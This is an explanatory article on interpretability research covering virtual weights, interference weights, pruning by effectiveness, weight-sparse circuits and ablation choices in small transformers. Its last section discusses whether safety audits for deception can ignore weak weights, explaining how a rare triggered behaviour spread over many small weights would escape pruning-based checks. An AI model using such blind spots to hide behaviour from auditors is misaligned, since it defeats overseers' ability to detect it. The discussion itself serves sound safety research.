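Individual neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Turner and colleagues therefore trained a transcoder, a second network that imitates the block of neurons using 4,096 internal features. Many of these have a recognisable meaning, such as "this is Chinese text". The researchers then multiplied together the matrices on each route between tokens, positions in the text, features and outputs. This gave them one number, a "virtual weight", for every pair of units that a route connects:

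| Route | Virtual weights (millions) |
|---|---|
| Current token or position to output | 21.0 |
| Current token or position to feature | 21.0 |
| Feature to output | 16.8 |
| Token or position to output, through attention | 83.9 |
| Token or position to feature, through attention | 83.9 |
| Pairs of tokens or positions that determine where attention goes | 104.9 |

The total is about 331 million, more than 100 times the number of parameters. With a correction for the transcoder's errors, the expanded model makes exactly the same predictions as the original.

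Each parameter contributes to thousands of virtual weights, so training can't adjust one virtual weight alone, and no edit to the original parameters is equivalent to deleting just one.

### Why some weights serve no purpose

The direct weight from a token to an output is the dot product of two lists of 256 numbers, found by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. A dot product is zero when the lists represent perpendicular directions, but a 256-dimensional space has room for only 256 mutually perpendicular directions. With 4,096 tokens, many directions have to overlap, so unrelated pairs get nonzero weights. Researchers call this crowding superposition, and they use the term "interference weights" for the connections it creates that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

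Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, demonstrated the effect in small networks that compress a set of features and then try to restore them. In one arrangement these networks learn, five features share a plane and point to the corners of a pentagon, so any two are 72 or 144 degrees apart. Ideally, each feature would have a weight of 1 to its own output and 0 to the other four. If the directions have length 1, the weight to its own output is 1, but the weights to the others are 0.31 for the two nearest and −0.81 for the two furthest.

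The network can still work well if only one feature is active at a time. It subtracts 0.31 from every output and sets negative results to zero, which leaves 0.69 for the active feature and zero for the others. The weights of −0.81 then have no effect, although they are nearly as large as the useful ones. But if two features 144 degrees apart are both active, the output for each is 1 − 0.81 − 0.31 = −0.12, which becomes zero, so the network misses both.

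In a more realistic version, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, the useful weights and the interference weights overlapped in size, so no cut-off could separate them. Olah and colleagues point out that the problem would be much easier if researchers could ignore small weights.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows, however, that overlap can help when features are strongly correlated. Each feature carries some information about the others, so the interference between them can reinforce the signal.

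### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues give each virtual weight two scores. Effectiveness measures how far the weight moves the model's output probabilities. If a is the list of amounts that the weight adds to the logits, and p is the list of output probabilities, then

effectiveness = ½ · E[Varₚ(a)]

Here E is the average over the tokens of the text, and Varₚ(a) is the variance of the amounts in a, with each output counted in proportion to its probability. A weight that added the same amount to every logit would score zero, since it wouldn't change any probability. The formula approximates how much the output probabilities differ with and without the weight, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

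A logistic regression has only one log-odds to change, so the formula becomes

effectiveness = ½ · E[p(1 − p)(wx)²]

In the earlier two-feature model, the weight of 0.1 has an effectiveness of ½ × 0.151 × 0.01, or about 0.0008 nats. The weight of 2 has an effectiveness of about 0.12 nats, 160 times as much. This ratio is smaller than the factor of 400 between the squared weights because p(1 − p) is small for cases with an extreme x₁.

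Helpfulness is the average rise in log loss when someone removes the weight. For a logistic regression with outcomes y of 1 or 0, it is

helpfulness = E[log(1 − p(1 − e^(−wx))) + wxy]

A positive score means the weight improves the predictions, and a negative score means it makes them worse. The weight of 0.1 has a helpfulness of 0.0008 nats, the rise calculated earlier, which is the same as its effectiveness. The weight of 2 has a helpfulness of about 0.23 nats, nearly twice its effectiveness. The effectiveness formula uses p(1 − p) from the full model, but removing x₁ moves the probabilities towards 50%, where p(1 − p) is larger. Effectiveness is therefore a good approximation of helpfulness for small weights but too low for this large one.

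The two scores agree so closely for the small weight because the outcomes follow the model's own probabilities. In that case the expected rise in loss equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which can't be negative. A weight can do harm on average only if some of the model's probabilities are wrong, as they are bound to be in a tiny model of human language.

Effectiveness also takes much less compute to measure. Turner and colleagues scored the effectiveness of all 331 million weights on about 537 million tokens of text. Helpfulness takes a lot of compute for weights that don't lead directly to an output, and a typical weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so even finding the sign of its average takes a lot of data. They therefore estimated helpfulness for samples of weights, using a billion tokens.

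### The largest weight from "IN"

The model correctly completes "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E". The direct weight from "IN" to "E" contributes to this, but the largest direct weight from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. So y is always 0 in the helpfulness formula, and removing this positive weight can only reduce the loss.

The harm is small because other routes through the model lower the probability of "utions". When y is 0, a positive weight can raise the loss by at most −log(1 − p). If p is one in a million, the weight raises the loss by at most about a millionth of a nat each time "IN" appears, so training does very little to correct it. This weight is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN".

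Sorting the weights by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second, and the most effective weights all lead to plausible upper-case continuations. Effectiveness also varies much more than size. Among the weights from "IN", the median size is about a third of the largest, but the median effectiveness is a ten-thousandth of the highest.

Ranking weights by size works well in some other parts of the model. The largest weights from the feature for Chinese text lead to Chinese punctuation and pieces of Chinese characters, and these weights are very helpful. But for a feature that responds to the ends of French words, the largest weights lead to Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moves the weights to Arabic script down the list but leaves some harmful weights near the top.

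In a third case, a small weight matters but is easy to overlook among larger ones. One feature is active mainly on line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive inputs come from the token's position in the text. These inputs take two routes that nearly cancel, so together they act almost like a constant. The direct weight from the line-break token is small and positive, yet it is among the most effective and helpful, along with strong negative weights from other kinds of white space. When the surrounding text is code, attention gives line breaks and other white space similar input, and the negative weights stop the feature from responding to the other white space.

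### How many weights can go

Turner and colleagues sampled 1,111 weights from all six routes to see how effectiveness and helpfulness relate across the whole model. The least effective weights had almost no influence on the loss, those in the middle were a mixture of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. On each route, the most effective helpful weight scored at least ten times as high as any harmful one.

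The researchers then removed weights from the expanded model, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text without retraining:

| Share of weights removed | Rise in loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.00015 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

A rise of 0.070 nats means the probability of the actual next token falls by about 7% on average (geometric mean). The unpruned model improves on uniform guessing by 4.94 nats, so the pruned version keeps almost 99% of that improvement. Removing the smallest weights instead did far more damage at every level of pruning.

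But 15% of 331 million is about 50 million weights, many more than the original 2.9 million parameters. When Turner and colleagues kept only 1% of the virtual weights, roughly the original number of parameters, the model became much worse.

Helpfulness scores suggest that better pruning wouldn't solve this problem. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had a positive average helpfulness and 12.7% were dead. The 47.6% is weak evidence by itself, because measurement noise alone would make about half of the live weights look helpful. But tens of percent remained after the researchers excluded weights whose confidence intervals included zero, which is stronger evidence. That would mean tens of millions of helpful weights in the whole model.

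Most of these contribute very little. Turner and colleagues added up the positive helpfulness scores and estimated how many weights are needed to keep a given share of the total. Keeping 90% takes 2.43% of all virtual weights, or about 8 million, while keeping 99% takes 13.6%, or about 45 million. The first estimate is based on roughly 190 weights in the sample. Both estimates also depend on individual scores adding up, which can fail when many weights are removed at once, as in the model with 400 weak features.

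*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) addresses this problem by learning which weights to keep as a group. On the 2025 toy model, this selection filtered out the interference weights and reached a lower loss than the full model.

Turner and colleagues suspect that the choice of units is a bigger obstacle than the choice of score. A model can have many important weights between individual tokens but only a few between groups of tokens, such as languages or parts of speech. For example, replacing the 20 copies of a word in the earlier model with their average would turn 20 weights of 0.1 into a single weight of 2.

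### Training with most weights at zero

Another approach is to force most of the weights to be zero during training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

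They then looked for circuits, small parts of a model that can perform a particular task on their own. For each of 20 simple tasks, they deleted as many internal units as possible while keeping the loss on the task below a target. To delete a unit, they fixed its value at its average over the training data, so it no longer responded to the input. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary transformers with a similar loss on the training data.

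One circuit, with 12 units and nine connections, determines whether quoted text in the code should end with a single or double quotation mark. One neuron detects the opening mark, another detects its type, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the text. Gao and colleagues confirmed that their circuits were enough to perform the tasks, and that deleting those circuits from the full model badly damaged its performance.

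The researchers also used a circuit to predict a mistake. The circuit for closing nested lists averages a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text, so a long list should weaken the signal and cause an error. The complete model made this error, and so did similarly capable ordinary transformers. This is better evidence that the circuit reflects the model's computation than a low loss on the original task is, because the researchers hadn't selected the circuit to make that prediction.

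Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, which is too much for sparse training to replace ordinary training. Gao and colleagues expect sparse models never to match the best models.

### Circuits that do something different from the model

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, reproduced much of this work with two-layer models trained on simple stories and found that the pruning method could produce misleading circuits. One test used a nonsense task in which the correct next word was "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 units that was more than 95% accurate. The circuit for choosing between "he" and "she", which the model had actually learned to do, had about ten units.

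Deleting units can create new behaviour because those units may have been cancelling the effects of others. In the suppressor example, deleting x₁ leaves −x₂, from which the noise d can be recovered exactly. An analyst searching for a small circuit that detects d would find one, even though the full model cancels d in its output.

Drori also compared circuits and models on new sentences. In "when Leo went to the shop, Mia urged him", the pronoun refers to the first person. Every sentence used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the gender opposite to that of the second name. The full model was right 89% of the time on sentences with one male and one female name and 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it can't have been relying on this shortcut. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of the resulting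 circuits used only the shortcut and almost always failed when the genders matched.

These results are a strong argument against judging a circuit only by its size and its loss on one task. They don't show that the OpenAI circuits are wrong or, as Drori points out, that sparse training is a bad idea. Drori replaced deleted units with zero because this produced smaller circuits, but later thought that averages, which Gao and colleagues used, might have given more faithful results. Gao and colleagues say that their own circuits are not fully faithful by the strictest available standard, under which an irrelevant unit should be replaceable by any value it normally takes.

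### Choosing the replacement value

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, explain why the replacement value matters so much. As with blanked pixels, ablation (disabling part of a network) can do more harm than the loss of information alone, because it may also supply false information, which they call spoofing. A value of zero may lead the rest of the network to treat the input as a different one, or may conflict with the outputs of other parts.

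To reduce spoofing, they replace the part's output with whichever constant gives the lowest loss. No other replacement that ignores the input can give a lower loss. A random replacement, for example, is a mixture of constants, so its average loss can't be lower than that of the best constant.

They tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, using sentences in which the model has to work out which of two people receives something. For the median component, replacement with the best constant raised the loss only 11.1% as much as replacement with zero, 17.7% as much as replacement with a value from a random other input (equivalent to shuffling), and 33.0% as much as replacement with the average value. Most of a typical component's apparent importance under the older methods therefore came from the replacement, not from the lost information.

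In a logistic regression, replacing a feature with a constant only changes the intercept. Optimal ablation is therefore the same as deleting the feature and refitting only the intercept, which puts it between the two forms of removal in the earlier cases. In the two-feature model, the best constant is the feature's mean, which is 0, so the result is the same as before.

The best constant depends on the inputs in the test. If a component always has the same value on one task, replacing it with that value doesn't affect the model's performance, even if the model couldn't do the task with any other value. Whether the component counts as important then depends on whether we are asking what varies within the task or what the task requires.

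More recent work confirms that conclusions can depend on which value replaces a removed part of the model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero arbitrary because there is no reason to expect it to be neutral to the model. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) searched for circuits by replacing each removed connection's value with its value from an altered prompt. When the researchers used average values instead, the circuits for one task scored 0.00 in two models, while a circuit for the same task in a third model still scored 0.92.

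Redundancy remains a problem even with a better replacement for the removed component. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked in GPT-2 small for backup components, which take over when others fail. Removing components one at a time identified the backups poorly, scoring from 0.60 to 0.75 depending on the replacement, where guessing would score 0.5. A method that accounts for joint removal scored at least 0.94 with all four replacements tested.

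### Can a safety check ignore the weak remainder?

Researchers hope to check language models for dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving users, by examining their internal workings. This would be much easier if they only had to examine the strong, helpful weights. Olah and colleagues think it quite likely that interference weights can be ignored when studying what a model has learned to pursue. Training doesn't favour these weights, and they exist only because the model has too few dimensions, so a learned strategy is unlikely to depend on them. But Olah and colleagues are not fully convinced, and say the claim "warrants serious scrutiny".

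The results from the tiny transformer partly support the optimistic view. Its most influential weights are all helpful, and its harmful weights have much less influence. Some safety tasks also need only a partial understanding of the model. For example, someone building a detector for one kind of statement may only need to find a few relevant features and test them on new examples, without accounting for every other weight.

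One argument against ignoring the remainder is that interference weights still affect the output. One hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model fail. The earlier linear classifier shows how an attacker can combine thousands of individually negligible effects. A weight that is unimportant to what the model learned to do can therefore still help an attacker change its output.

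Another problem is that both scores are averages over ordinary text, though this matters less than it may seem for a single strong weight. Suppose a weight changes one logit by 5 when the probability is 50%, but does so only once in the 537 million tokens. Its effectiveness is about 6 × 10⁻⁹ nats, still above the cut-off of 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ for removing 85% of the weights, so the weight would be kept.

The danger is greater if the same effect is spread over 1,000 weights that each change the logit by 0.005. Even if they all acted together once every 4,000 tokens, each would fall just below the cut-off, and pruning would remove the whole group. The average loss would rise by only about 0.0005 nats, too little for anyone to notice from the loss that a behaviour had disappeared. If the trigger never appears in the text, even a very large weight gets a score of zero. Almost 16 million of the virtual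 weights had an effectiveness of exactly zero.

The evidence therefore supports ignoring many weak weights when describing typical behaviour, but not when trying to rule out a rare behaviour or an attack. Turner and colleagues, who studied one tiny model, don't claim otherwise, and they say their scores don't scale well to the largest models.

A stricter test would let an adversary choose what to remove. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split its weight matrices into simple parts and trained a second network to predict which parts the model needs for each input. The model should then give nearly the same output when any combination of the other parts is removed, including one chosen to do as much damage as possible. When everything outside a circuit is removed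 at once, harmful effects can cancel and go unnoticed, and this test makes that less likely. It still covers only the inputs that the researchers supply, so a part that looks unnecessary on all of them could matter on another.
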